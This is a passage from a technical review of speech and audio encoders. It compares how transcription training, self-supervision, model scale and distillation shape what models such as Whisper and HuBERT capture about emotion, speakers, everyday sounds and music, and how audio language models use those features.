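Even the drop in the last layer's score depended on the amount of training. Li included a third version, trained to transcribe only 100 hours of speech, and its last layer scored about 60% on both datasets, at least as well as the original. He suggests that moderate training adds useful information about words before much of the sound is lost, an explanation that fits IEMOCAP better than RAVDESS.

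*Seeds Before Objectives* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Garhwali, an Indian language, found a similar division by depth. It trained linear probes to transcribe speech from the layers of w2v-BERT 2.0, a self-supervised encoder, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' word error rate by 9 percentage points at layer 4 and by 53 at layer 24. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the middle layers in Li's test survived because training for transcription mostly changes the top layers.

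If the whole encoder is fine-tuned for the new task, the effect of earlier transcription training depends on the encoder. *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wang, Boumadane and Heba, 2021) compared three models with and without 960 hours of transcription training. Emotion scores are accuracies on IEMOCAP speakers not heard in training, and speaker-verification scores are equal error rates on VoxCeleb1.

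| Model | Emotion, without | Emotion, with | Speaker error, without | Speaker error, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 70.8% | 64.2% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 71.0% | 68.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| HuBERT Large | 72.3% | 72.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that speech-recognition training loses information about tone of voice. That fits the results for wav2vec 2.0 but not for HuBERT, which after that training did no worse at recognising emotion and made fewer errors in recognising speakers. HuBERT Large had first learned from 60,000 hours of unlabelled speech, compared with 960 for both wav2vec 2.0 models, and perhaps what it learned from the extra data was harder to overwrite. The table can't confirm this, because the models also had different self-supervised objectives.

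Whisper has no earlier version of this kind to compare with, since OpenAI trained it for transcription from the start. The relevant comparison is with no speech training at all, and there transcription looks much better. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) describes a language model that takes in speech without a separate encoder. Training it first on large-scale speech recognition improved its results on emotion, speaker verification, gender and age. Its authors suspect that some of the gain came from the words, though better acoustic representations may also have contributed. The extra stage also added more speech data, so the objective wasn't the only change.

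In the closest before-and-after test on Whisper, Yue and colleagues trained Whisper Medium further to transcribe dysarthric speech. Classifiers on its earliest and latest layers then detected dysarthria about as well as before. Because Whisper had already been trained to transcribe speech, this shows only that more transcription training did little harm.

### When transcription needs pitch

Pepino and colleagues' example of pitch doesn't hold for every language. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable can change which word it is, so a recogniser that ignored pitch would make mistakes. *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024) compared encoders before and after speech-recognition training. After training, a Mandarin model represented tone better and an English model represented word stress better. The improvement was clearest in the last four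 layers, the same layers that lost information about emotion in the wav2vec 2.0 tests.

Phrasal accent, the emphasis a speaker puts on part of a sentence, improved less. The authors' explanation is that spelling identifies a word, and so implicitly records its tone or stress, but probably doesn't record which word the speaker chose to emphasise.

*How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?* (2025) fine-tuned the same self-supervised encoder, XLS-R, on different tasks and tested how well probes could then identify lexical tone. Speech recognition in the language being tested helped most. Mandarin recognition was the second most helpful task, and even English recognition helped a little. Training on emotion, gender or speaker identity made almost no difference, although all three depend heavily on the voice.

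An encoder becomes better at the distinctions its training target needs, so we shouldn't expect transfer between two tasks just because both are about the voice or both are about words. Representing pitch would also help Whisper more than English-only recognisers, because its training included tonal languages, which use pitch to distinguish words. But distinguishing words by pitch is different from recognising anger by it, and neither study tested whether the improvement carried over to emotion recognition.

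### Encoders trained on sounds, tested on speech

If the training target matters this much, an encoder trained to label everyday sounds should have the opposite weaknesses to Whisper's. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Do sound event representations generalize to other audio tasks?*, froze two networks trained on AudioSet's labels and added linear classifiers. The better network reached 94.1% on ESC-50. Both beat an earlier transfer method at recognising where a recording was made, such as in a park or a station.

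On music tagging, both networks did slightly better than an earlier system whose encoder had been trained on music tags. So training on the closest task doesn't always give the best result, though the systems also differed in other ways. The frozen networks reached at most 18.0% at recognising 700 human actions from sound alone, compared with 21.9% for a network trained from scratch. Some of these actions, such as peeling a banana, have no distinctive sound.

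Kumar and colleagues included no speech tasks. *An empirical study of weakly supervised audio tagging embeddings* (Dinkel, Yan and colleagues, 2022) included some, and also trained the same networks from scratch for each task, a control that most transfer studies lack. The table gives accuracies for the study's smaller tagger, MobileNetV2 (3 million parameters). The last column is for BYOL-A, a self-supervised network of about 5 million parameters trained on the same AudioSet recordings without their labels.

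| Task | Tagger's network, from scratch | Tagger, frozen | Tagger, fine-tuned | BYOL-A, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 59.9% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 86.5% |
| Emotion (RAVDESS) | 46.5% | 50.9% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Keywords | 96.2% | 49.1% | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| Intent | 99.1% | 17.4% | 99.5% | 67.1% |
| Speaker | 44.9% | 19.0% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

The frozen tagger was excellent on everyday sounds and very poor on intent, which depends on the words. AudioSet contains plenty of speech but labels it only with categories like "speech" or "conversation", so training didn't require the tagger to distinguish words.

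Fine-tuning the tagger raised its intent recognition score from 17.4% to 99.5%, but almost none of that is due to transfer, because the same network reached 99.1% when trained from scratch. The tagger's original training did help with everyday sounds and with emotion, where fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 20 points.

The comparison with BYOL-A comes close to changing the training objective while keeping the data fixed. BYOL-A learns by matching different altered versions of the same clip. Like the tagger, it was never taught words, yet a linear classifier identified intent correctly from its features nearly four times as often as from the tagger's. The recordings therefore contained information about intent, but predicting the tagger's labels did not require keeping it. BYOL-A, which trained without labels, scored 6 points lower than the tagger on ESC-50. The networks' designs also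 differ, so not all of the gap is due to the objective, but a 50-point gap on intent is hard to explain otherwise.

### Same data, different objective

For emotion, the nearest equivalent is a test in *Qieemo* (2025), which presents an emotion recogniser built on a speech-recognition encoder. The paper compares that encoder with self-supervised models that it describes as pretrained on the same dataset. The speech-recognition encoder was only 0.78% less accurate than data2vec 2.0. The best model, emotion2vec, had been trained further on emotional speech. Accuracy with the speech-recognition encoder rose up to its ninth block and then fell. With the same data, training on transcription instead of self-supervision seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, provided the classifier could use the middle of the network.

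Differences between encoders that seem to come from the training objective can have another cause. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) examines HuBERT's training rounds, in which each round's network produces the clusters that the next must predict. After one round, HuBERT's layers resembled wav2vec 2.0's in how closely they matched words and speakers, but they diverged after the second. Wav2vec 2.0 still resembled the first-round models when trained for as many steps as both HuBERT rounds combined, so the difference came from the relabelling and not the extra training. A third round brought HuBERT's last layers closer to words and further from speaker identity. HuBERT never saw a transcript, so an encoder can lose speaker information without being trained to transcribe speech.

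The two kinds of training are also becoming harder to separate. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder of Whisper large-v3's design that the Chinese company iFlytek trained on up to 13 million hours of audio without transcripts. The encoder learned to predict codes for hidden stretches of audio, as in self-supervised learning, but the codes came from a speech recogniser trained on 1.5 million hours of transcribed speech. Transcription therefore shaped the encoder's training targets before it was trained on any transcripts itself.

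*The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (2026) has the strictest design. It used the same network, recordings and random seeds for every objective, and repeated the main comparison with ten seeds. The objective made a difference much too large to be chance. But the networks had only 7.1 million parameters, were trained on 11 hours of speech, and were tested on telling speech sounds apart. The result doesn't show how the objective affects emotion recognition with an encoder 90 times as large.

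### Size, variety and languages

Comparing Whisper models of different sizes gives the best evidence on scale, because OpenAI trained them on the same data for the same task. Larger models do better on acted emotion and everyday sounds, but the gains are mostly small compared with the effects of changing which layer's features are used or changing the training target.

Self-supervised models show a similar pattern. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of 11 released models and found that larger models were better at recognizing speakers and emotion but hardly better on pitch. Speaker accuracy rose from 76.8% with HuBERT Base to 95.2% with Large, but Large also had over 60 times as much training audio. X-Large, trained on the same audio as Large, reached only 95.6%.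 The emotion scores are less informative because always answering "neutral" would score about 84%, the share of clips given that label by default.

Varied training data is the most popular explanation for Whisper's success, but it has the least experimental support. Gong and colleagues credit it for Whisper's sensitivity to background sounds. In the only experiment here that changed variety alone, more varied data made a small CTC recogniser less sensitive to such sounds. Li, Yuan and Lee trained one version on clean audiobooks and another on the same audiobooks with added noise and music. The noise-trained version made fewer transcription errors, and its deeper layers removed the noise more thoroughly. Whisper may behave differently because it has far more capacity and a decoder, but no one has shown that variety made it keep background sounds.

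Controlled fine-tuning experiments on tone and stress show that the language of the transcripts affects which uses of pitch an encoder represents. For emotion, the only evidence is from EmoBox, where Whisper's lead was often larger outside English. EmoBox compares released models, so it isn't a controlled test of language.

### Ranking the causes

The table orders the causes by how well experiments support them, which may not be the order of their importance in Whisper.

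| Cause | Best evidence | Type of evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which distinctions the training target needs | Tests before and after speech recognition; frozen taggers on speech | Controlled, or nearly so | Large, especially in the last layers |
| Encoder size | Whisper's own sizes; HuBERT Large and X-Large | Nearly controlled | Usually modest |
| Number and choice of languages | Fine-tuning for tone and stress; EmoBox for emotion | Controlled for tone and stress only | Clear for tone, uncertain for emotion |
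| A decoder in place of a thin output layer | Whisper's last layers against those of CTC recognisers | Released models | Possibly large |
| Variety of recordings | Small recognisers with added noise; Whisper against its rivals | Controlled only on a small scale | Unknown |

Task similarity belongs in the top row, but only if it means that the tasks need the same distinctions. Training on transcription helped with lexical tone, but training on emotion didn't, even though emotion and tone both use pitch. *Auden-Voice* (2025), a study of training methods for a general voice encoder, gives another example. Training the encoder to match recordings with written descriptions mainly improved retrieval, without the expected improvement in how well it captured the voice. Training on several tasks at once gave the most balanced results.

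A fair test of the effects of training task and training data would need four encoders with Whisper's design. Two would learn to transcribe speech, one from audiobooks and the other from varied web recordings. The other two would learn from the same two sets of recordings, one set each, by predicting hidden stretches of audio. All four would need the same number of hours of audio in the same languages. The experimenter would also have to delete notes such as "[Music]" from the web transcripts, because otherwise the web data would differ from the audiobooks in sound labels as well as variety.

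Such an experiment is feasible on a smaller scale. *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?* (2026) reports training several encoders of Whisper's design, some to transcribe only and some to translate as well. It covers only four languages because repeating Whisper's full training would have cost too much. Probing every layer of the four encoders described above could separate the explanations. If both web-trained encoders recognised everyday sounds and both audiobook-trained ones failed, the variety of the training audio would be the main cause. If the two encoders trained to transcribe gave similar results despite their different training audio, the main cause would be the task.

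## Can further training make a speech encoder general?

Further training can make a speech encoder much better at everyday sounds, music and emotion, often with little loss of performance on speech. Developers can train the encoder on a mixture of audio, train a new encoder to reproduce the outputs of several specialized encoders, or train the encoder as part of an audio language model. The last method produced the winners of a 2026 competition, and the top two entries both used encoders that began as Whisper. But some of their lead may be due to familiar test data, and the published comparisons change too many things at once to show which method is best.

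### Training on a mixture of audio

In Whisper-AT, fine-tuning Whisper on AudioSet had already improved its audio tagging, but that adapts the encoder to only one task. In *Whisper-AuT*, Salesforce researchers tried to adapt it to a wider range of tasks.

1. They gathered about 20 million clips, of which 80% were speech, 10% everyday sound and 10% music.
2. They paired the speech with human transcripts. Commercial AI models wrote captions for the other clips, describing instruments, mood and sound events.
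3. They trained the encoder and decoder of Whisper large-v3 together to produce these texts, going through the data twice.
4. They discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

The decoder can't reliably caption a recording of a barking dog unless the encoder's output contains information about the barking. Training on captions therefore pushes the encoder to represent sounds that transcripts leave out.

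With a linear probe, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 77.5% on ESC-50, from 81.0% to 86.0% on GTZAN and from 87.6% to 88.3% on keyword spotting. The ESC-50 gain may be inflated, since other groups got higher scores from original Whisper encoders. The GTZAN gain amounts to ten more correct answers out of 200. The researchers conclude that the encoder fully preserves its speech abilities, but their only speech test was keyword spotting with 12 classes. An encoder could do as well on that test and still have become worse at transcription or at recognising speakers.

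The training took only 23 hours on eight graphics processors. Salesforce's researchers hope an audio language model built on the new encoder will need less training on sound and music. Their own captioning model, which uses the original Whisper encoder, needed about 184 million samples. They leave testing the new encoder in that model to future work.

Schuhmann and colleagues used captions to teach Whisper Small about emotion. They collected about 9,000 hours of speech, half of it synthetic acting and half from online videos such as vlogs and documentaries. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 then rated 40 emotions in every clip from 0 to 4. It took several attempts to find a form in which Whisper could learn from these ratings:

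- When they trained Whisper to output the 40 numbers directly, it produced meaningless sequences of digits. A special output layer for ordered ratings didn't solve the problem.
- When they turned the ratings into sentences with fixed templates, Whisper did better, but its captions were repetitive and unnatural.
- When Gemini paraphrased the template sentences, Whisper produced the best captions.

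That form of the labels may have worked best because Whisper's decoder could already produce varied sentences. The finished system's correlation with human ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for Gemini, which had supplied the training labels. A model trained on another model's labels can outperform it when some of the labelling errors cancel out over two million clips. But the test clips came from the same synthetic collection as half the training data, and the account of the training doesn't mention removing them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work on unfamiliar human voices.

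A company with enough data can train an encoder from scratch instead of starting from Whisper's weights. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in text, images, audio and video. They trained its encoder, AuT (Audio Transformer), on 20 million hours of audio, about 30 times as much as Whisper's original training set. Salesforce's 20 million clips, cut to 30 seconds at most, total less than 1% of AuT's training audio. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), 80% of AuT's data was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10% was speech in other languages, and 10% was for audio understanding tasks.

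AuT learns with a decoder, as Whisper does. Its encoder has about 600 million parameters, nearly as many as Whisper large-v3's, and produces 12.5 vectors per second of audio, compared with Whisper's 50. The team trained it with attention windows of 1 to 8 seconds so it can handle live audio as well as complete recordings.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to AuT, also trained from scratch, on 40 million hours of audio with text generated by the Qwen3-ASR recogniser. The share of languages other than Chinese and English rose to 30%. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) also gives 40 million hours for a training stage that it calls identical to Qwen3-Omni's, so it is unclear how much audio the first AuT was trained on. Comparing AuT with Whisper can't isolate the effect of the 10% of audio understanding data, because the two also differ in design and in the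 amount of speech they were trained on.

### Learning from several specialists

Some tasks seem to place conflicting demands on an encoder. A recogniser should give the same transcript whoever is speaking, but a speaker-verification system has to tell speakers apart whatever they say. In *MT2KD*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used labelled data to train one network on transcription, sound tagging and speaker verification at once. It did worse on every task than a network of the same design trained on that task alone.

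They got much better results from distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of teacher networks.

1. Three frozen teachers process unlabelled audio. The teacher for words is the encoder of Whisper large-v3, the teacher for everyday sounds is BEATs, and the teacher for voices is ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network.
2. The student learns to predict Whisper's vectors, BEATs's scores for the 527 AudioSet labels, and the single vector with which ECAPA-TDNN describes a speaker. Its total loss is a weighted sum of the three errors, $\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sounds}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$.
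3. The researchers freeze the parts that the speaker output depends on and fine-tune the rest to transcribe audiobooks. BEATs's scores remain as targets, so that the student doesn't forget how to tag sounds.

| System | Word errors, clean / harder audiobooks | AudioSet, mAP | Speaker equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three teachers, each on its own task | 4.4% / 6.3% | 48.6 | 0.9% |
| Student's design, one network per task | 2.2% / 5.5% | 44.0 | 2.4% |
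| Student's design, all tasks at once | 2.7% / 6.6% | 35.6 | 5.1% |
| Student after distillation and fine-tuning | 2.4% / 5.6% | 45.9 | 1.1% |

The distilled student has only 66 million parameters and comes close to the best specialist on each task. It makes fewer transcription errors than Whisper partly because it trained on the same kind of audiobooks used in the test. Yang and colleagues also suggest that Whisper's different text conventions add to its error count.

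The student's success depended on which layer supplied the speaker information. In a small-scale test of distillation for words and speakers together, the speaker error rate was 9.4% when the speaker output used the third of the student's six blocks, but 45.4%, close to guessing, when it used the last. Whisper's best speaker information is also found well before its final layer. A general encoder may therefore need outputs from different layers for different tasks, and a product that uses only the last layer would miss part of what the encoder can do.

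In another experiment, they trained a student network to imitate only Whisper's vectors on audiobooks, then trained it on labelled data for all three tasks. It scored 38.0 on AudioSet, compared with 35.6 for a network that had skipped the imitation, and its speaker error rate was 3.2% rather than 5.1%. The student apparently learned something from Whisper's vectors that is useful for sounds and voices as well as words, though the additional training may account for part of the gain.

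The student was tested only on the three tasks it had learned, so the results show that one network can do several tasks, but not that it would transfer to new ones. In *USAD 2.0*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) aimed for broader coverage and tested their student on many more tasks. Their first three teachers are all self-supervised: WavLM for speech, ATST-Frame for everyday sound and MuQ for music. This student learns from about 150,000 hours of audio and imitates several layers of each teacher.

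Each clip has a label for its domain, and the matching teacher counts for more. With $M$ teachers, the matching one has the weight

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M - 1},$$

and each of the others has $1/(\alpha + M - 1)$. Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so WavLM has 83% of the weight on a speech clip and the other two have 8% each. They keep the mismatched teachers because real recordings often mix domains. In a small version of the student, equal weights raised the error rate for recognising phonemes (speech sounds) from 8.7% to 13.3%. Removing the music teacher cut accuracy at naming an instrument's pitch from 70.3% to 49.1%, so broad training data alone was not enough.

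A short second stage trains the student to imitate the last layers of the supervised encoders from Whisper large-v3 and Audio Flamingo 3. The table includes two older styles of test and XARES-LLM, which connects a frozen encoder to a small language model.

| Encoder | Parameters | HEAR (mixed tasks) | MARBLE (music) | XARES-LLM, classification | XARES-LLM, transcription and captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
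| Student, first stage only | 695 million | 82.5 | 75.7 | 0.708 | 0.485 |
| Student, both stages | 695 million | 84.4 | 75.0 | 0.772 | 0.611 |
| Largest student, both stages | 1,036 million | 84.4 | 75.6 | 0.783 | 0.624 |
| Whisper and Audio Flamingo 3 side by side | 1,274 million | 81.8 | 72.4 | 0.806 | 0.685 |

The supervised teachers helped most when a language model had to use the vectors, and they slightly lowered the music score. The self-supervised stage was still useful, since a student that learned from the supervised teachers without it scored 0.731 and 0.574 on the two language-model tests. The full student beats its teachers on HEAR, and Chang and colleagues present it as a replacement for them. For use with a language model, however, running Whisper and Audio Flamingo 3 together still gives better results, with somewhat more computation.

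### Changing the targets instead of adding teachers

*JASPER* (George, Ameenudeen and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder without teacher models or labelled data. The encoder has 95 million parameters and learns from 1,000 hours of audiobooks and 1,000 hours of AudioSet. It predicts two kinds of cluster labels for hidden 160-millisecond stretches of audio. The first kind, as in HuBERT, covers each 20-millisecond step. The second describes the spectrogram of the whole stretch in each of eight frequency bands. The first target follows the order of events in time, which matters for speech. The second shows how energy spreads across frequencies, which helps to distinguish a siren from an engine.

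They also trained HuBERT on the same 2,000 hours. This helps separate the effects of the recordings from those of the method, which few other comparisons in this field allow.

| Task | Released HuBERT, speech only | HuBERT, mixed audio | JASPER, mixed audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 77.5% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Music genre (GTZAN) | 74.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Speaker (VoxCeleb1) | 86.7% | 64.6% | 91.2% |
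| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 68.3% | 66.3% | 68.8% |
| Keywords | 96.1% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Word errors in transcription (lower is better) | 8.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% |

Adding everyday audio to HuBERT's training greatly improved music genre classification but helped only a little on ESC-50, and it made speaker recognition and transcription worse. JASPER's method recovered the speaker score and added 7.5 points on ESC-50. It did not fully recover transcription, so the more general encoder still transcribed worse than the released HuBERT. The released HuBERT may have had different training settings, which makes the first column less comparable than the other two.

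JASPER scored 0.702 on X-ARES, ahead of Whisper Base at 0.646, although Whisper was trained on 340 times as much audio. When a language model took the encoders' vectors as input, the two scored almost the same on classification, at 0.66 and 0.65, and Whisper Base led on ESC-50 by 63% to 56%. George and colleagues see the results as evidence of balanced performance across domains. That is a fair description of JASPER's overall profile, but its strong ESC-50 result depends on a probe that can use all the layers.

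### Training inside a language model

If developers let the encoder's weights change while training an audio language model, learning from mistakes in the model's replies also corrects the encoder. The encoder can then learn from any question about a recording, whether it concerns the words, the speaker's mood or the instruments.

*The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find the best encoder for such models. The organisers froze each submitted encoder and connected it to SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters. They chose a small model so that scores would depend mainly on the encoder. For each encoder, they trained a projection layer and adapted the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The language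 model then had to write the correct label as text.

The classification track used 15 public datasets and 6 hidden from the teams. The overall score is the average of the public mean and the hidden mean, so each hidden dataset counts 2.5 times as much as a public one. The table shows eight of the 23 entries. FSD50k is a tagging test with 200 sound labels, and FMA Small has songs in eight genres.

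| Entry and its encoders | Rank | Overall | FSD50k | CREMA-D | FMA Small | GTZAN | Spoken language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUVoice: Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio | 1 | 91.2 | 32.1 | 87.9 | 95.9 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
| THU-HSCI-2: Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 | 2 | 90.8 | 33.9 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 87.3 |
| trans-encoder: Step-Audio 2 | 3 | 90.0 | 32.4 | 87.3 | 73.1 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| IASP Lab: Qwen2-Audio, Whisper | 4 | 89.4 | 30.9 | 85.2 | 71.6 | 89.9 | 97.5 |
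| MIT SLS: USAD | 5 | 88.4 | 27.5 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| EncodexPOL: Audio Flamingo 3, Whisper | 6 | 88.1 | 30.8 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| LvDouSha: Whisper | 8 | 84.2 | 12.3 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 83.8 | 97.1 |
| NTU_BIO: Qwen3-ASR | 15 | 75.9 | 9.1 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 78.8 | 79.9 |

The top three entries all used encoders from audio language models. The entry built on Whisper alone came eighth, 7 points behind the winner overall, and its FSD50k score was less than half the winner's. These FSD50k scores can't be compared with ordinary tagging results, because the language model writes a list of labels instead of giving every label a score. Whisper alone beat all of the top three at identifying the spoken language, so the encoders with broader training may have lost a little of what Whisper does best.

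At least two of the encoders behind the leading entries are based on Whisper. Chang and colleagues report that Audio Flamingo 3's encoder started from Whisper Large and then learned from captions and transcripts together. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes Qwen2-Audio's encoder as Whisper-based. The first and second entries therefore use only Whisper-based encoders, and the competition shows how much more a Whisper encoder can do after further training. Dinkel and colleagues don't give the origin of Step-Audio 2's encoder.

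### Had the winners trained on the test datasets?

The competition's organisers don't report checking whether the submitted encoders had already been trained on the public datasets. The FMA Small scores suggest that one had. The three entries with Audio Flamingo 3's encoder scored between 87% and 96%, and no other entry scored above 73.1%. These three had no clear lead on GTZAN, though they should have if their encoder were simply better at recognising genre. One came first with 93.9%, but only 1 point ahead of an entry without that encoder, and another scored 84.9%. The USAD student, which was trained to imitate the same encoder, scored only 64.4% on FMA Small. Earlier training on FMA recordings and their genre labels would explain this pattern, but the scores alone can't prove it.

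The competition paper uses the same identifier for FMA Small and a gender-recognition task, which makes the results table ambiguous. George and colleagues' list of the benchmark's 15 public tasks includes FMA Small but not the gender-recognition task.

Scores on CREMA-D show a similar jump. The five entries that used encoders from Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 or Step-Audio 2 scored between 83% and 88%, while no other entry passed 74.2%. Here the encoders may have learned either about emotion in general or from CREMA-D itself.

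Familiarity with FMA Small can't explain the winner's whole lead. Without that dataset, THUVoice still averages 84.5 on the public datasets, compared with 74.9 for the entry built on Whisper alone. On the hidden datasets, whose contents no team knew, the lead shrinks to 97.2 against 94.5. But the hidden tasks are too easy to show whether the large gap on public data reflects general ability or familiarity. They have only two to four classes (one task is to detect whether a recording contains a finger snap), and most of the better entries score near the maximum.

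### Does the language model itself make the difference?

Dinkel and colleagues conclude that including a language model in the encoder's training is the most effective current method. The leaderboard results are consistent with that conclusion but don't show that the language model is the cause. The top two entries each combined two encoders, and Audio Flamingo 3's encoder was trained on captions and transcripts much as Whisper-AuT was. A fair test would be to train the same Whisper encoder twice on the same clips and captions, once with its own decoder and once with a large language model.

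Other entries show that a language model is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Qwen3-ASR's encoder was trained on many tasks inside Qwen3-Omni and then mostly on transcription, but the entry that used it came fifteenth. The final stage may have made the encoder less general, or the team may have combined its features poorly. In the competition's other track, on transcription and captioning, an entry that combined Whisper with WavLM Base+ came second with 65.2, 0.7 points behind the winner. Chang and colleagues also found that Whisper Large did better on those tasks than any other single encoder of its size, including Audio Flamingo 3's.

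An experiment on captioning gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Enhancing Automated Audio Captioning via Large Language Models with Optimized Audio Encoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) connected an audio encoder to a language model and trained the system to describe sounds. Tonmoy and colleagues report the results of the paper's encoder comparison, which kept the connector and language model the same. The captions were scored with SPIDEr-FL, which is higher when they agree with human captions and lower when their sentences are faulty.

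| Encoder | Training of the encoder | SPIDEr-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper family | None (frozen) | 44.8 |
| Whisper family | LoRA | 44.8 |
| Whisper family | All weights | 44.0 |
| Sound-event encoder | None (frozen) | 49.6 |

Adapting the Whisper-family encoder brought no improvement, while switching to a frozen sound-event encoder added almost 5 points. The sound-event encoder may have benefited from overlap with its training data, because such encoders usually train on AudioSet, the source of the clips in AudioCaps, a standard captioning dataset. But that wouldn't explain why the Whisper-family encoder didn't improve with training. The amount of data might, since AudioCaps has about 45,000 training clips and Salesforce's researchers used more than 400 times as many. Liu and colleagues evidently saw some use in encoder training, because their final system adapts a sound-event encoder, CED,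 with LoRA.

Tonmoy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for ESC-50 on each layer's output from the frozen encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni, which began as Whisper large-v3 and was then trained for much longer. Accuracy rose steadily with depth and reached 92.4% at the last layer. They conclude that the extra training corrected a weakness in the original Whisper, whose last layers favour speech. They did not run the same test on Whisper large-v3, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

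The difference between layers is more informative, because it compares results from the same test. In Gong and colleagues' test of the original Whisper-Large, a weighted sum of all layers beat the last layer by 90.2% to 87.0%. In the Qwen2.5-Omni encoder, the weighted sum scored 89.3%, which was worse than the last layer alone. Adding the earlier layers no longer helped the classifier. This matters because an audio language model usually receives only the encoder's final output.

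Tonmoy and colleagues take their probe and the captioning experiment as evidence that further adapting the audio encoder isn't worthwhile in a system like theirs. That is reasonable for an encoder that has already had this training, but the results are weak evidence about an original Whisper encoder trained on millions of varied clips. Even the Qwen2.5-Omni encoder's 92.4% is below the 97% that CED, a specialist with 85 million parameters, reaches on the same sounds.

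## What happens when the encoder feeds a language model?

An audio language model can fail to use information that its encoder supplies. Jo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Whisper Small's vectors, and it correctly identified the type of instrument playing a note 97% of the time. A language model that received the same vectors chose the right answer 14% of the time. A language model's wrong answer about a sound or a speaker's mood is therefore weak evidence that the encoder's vectors lack that information.

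### From sound to answer

Suppose someone gives an audio language model a clip of a barking dog and asks, "Which sound is this? A) rain, B) dog, C) siren. Answer with the letter." Most such models process the clip in four stages. The sizes below come from Jo and colleagues' system.

1. The encoder turns the clip into vectors, each with 768 numbers if the encoder is Whisper Small.
2. The projector, a small trained network, converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for its own tokens, here 2,560 numbers.
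3. The language model's 32 layers process the converted vectors together with the words of the question, as if the sound were more text.
4. The output layer takes the last layer's vector $h$ at the final position and computes a score $w_v^\top h$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row of weights, $w_v$. The token with the highest score becomes the answer.

The model answers correctly only if the barking changes $h$ in a way that raises the score of "B" above those of "A" and "C". If the barking changes $h$ in a direction that barely affects those three scores, a probe trained on $h$ can still detect the dog, but the model will answer wrongly.

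### Two early designs

*Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes LTU-AS. For each clip, the system gives the language model LLaMA both the transcript from Whisper's decoder and the output of Whisper-AT's time-and-layer Transformer, which is 25 vectors for ten seconds of audio. Whisper stays frozen, and training changes only 49 million of the system's 8.5 billion parameters.

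Because the words and the sound arrive separately, Gong and colleagues could remove either one and measure the effect.

| Task | Both inputs | Sound only | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50), accuracy | 80.8% | 81.9% | 7.7% |
| Emotion (IEMOCAP), accuracy | 65.2% | 58.6% | 45.4% |
| Speaker's gender, macro-F1 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 42.0 |
| Music genre (GTZAN), accuracy | 50.3% | 48.2% | 21.5% |
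| Word errors in transcription (lower is better) | 4.9% | 97.2% | 20.0% |

With only the transcript, the model reached 45% accuracy on emotion, where chance is 25%, but it did better with only the sound. For gender, adding the transcript made its answers worse. The model was trained on speech with both inputs, so its scores with only one may be too low.

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses two encoders, Whisper large-v2 for speech and BEATs for other sounds. Both produce 50 vectors per second, so the system joins the two vectors for each moment into one longer vector. A connector then summarises every 17 joined vectors, about a third of a second of audio, as one input to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

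After its main training, SALMONN often gave a transcript or a caption instead of answering the question. It never produced a story when instructed to, and it followed the instruction on only 29% of spoken questions. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting. They largely fixed it with 12 more training steps, each on one story about a clip. The model then wrote a story every time and followed the instruction on 98% of the spoken questions, with no increase in word errors on clean audiobooks. Accuracy on IEMOCAP also rose, from 63% to 69%. The encoders were frozen throughout, so the problem must have been in the later stages.

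### Do these models listen or transcribe?

A common complaint is that audio language models respond to the words and neglect the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. Its clips fall into four groups: neutral words in varied tones, words and tone that agree, words and tone that conflict (as in sarcasm), and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. For clips with words, each model answers from the transcript alone, from the sound alone, and from both together.

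The table shows two of the five models that accept sound. Its last column gives the score for always choosing the most common emotion when the model receives the sound.

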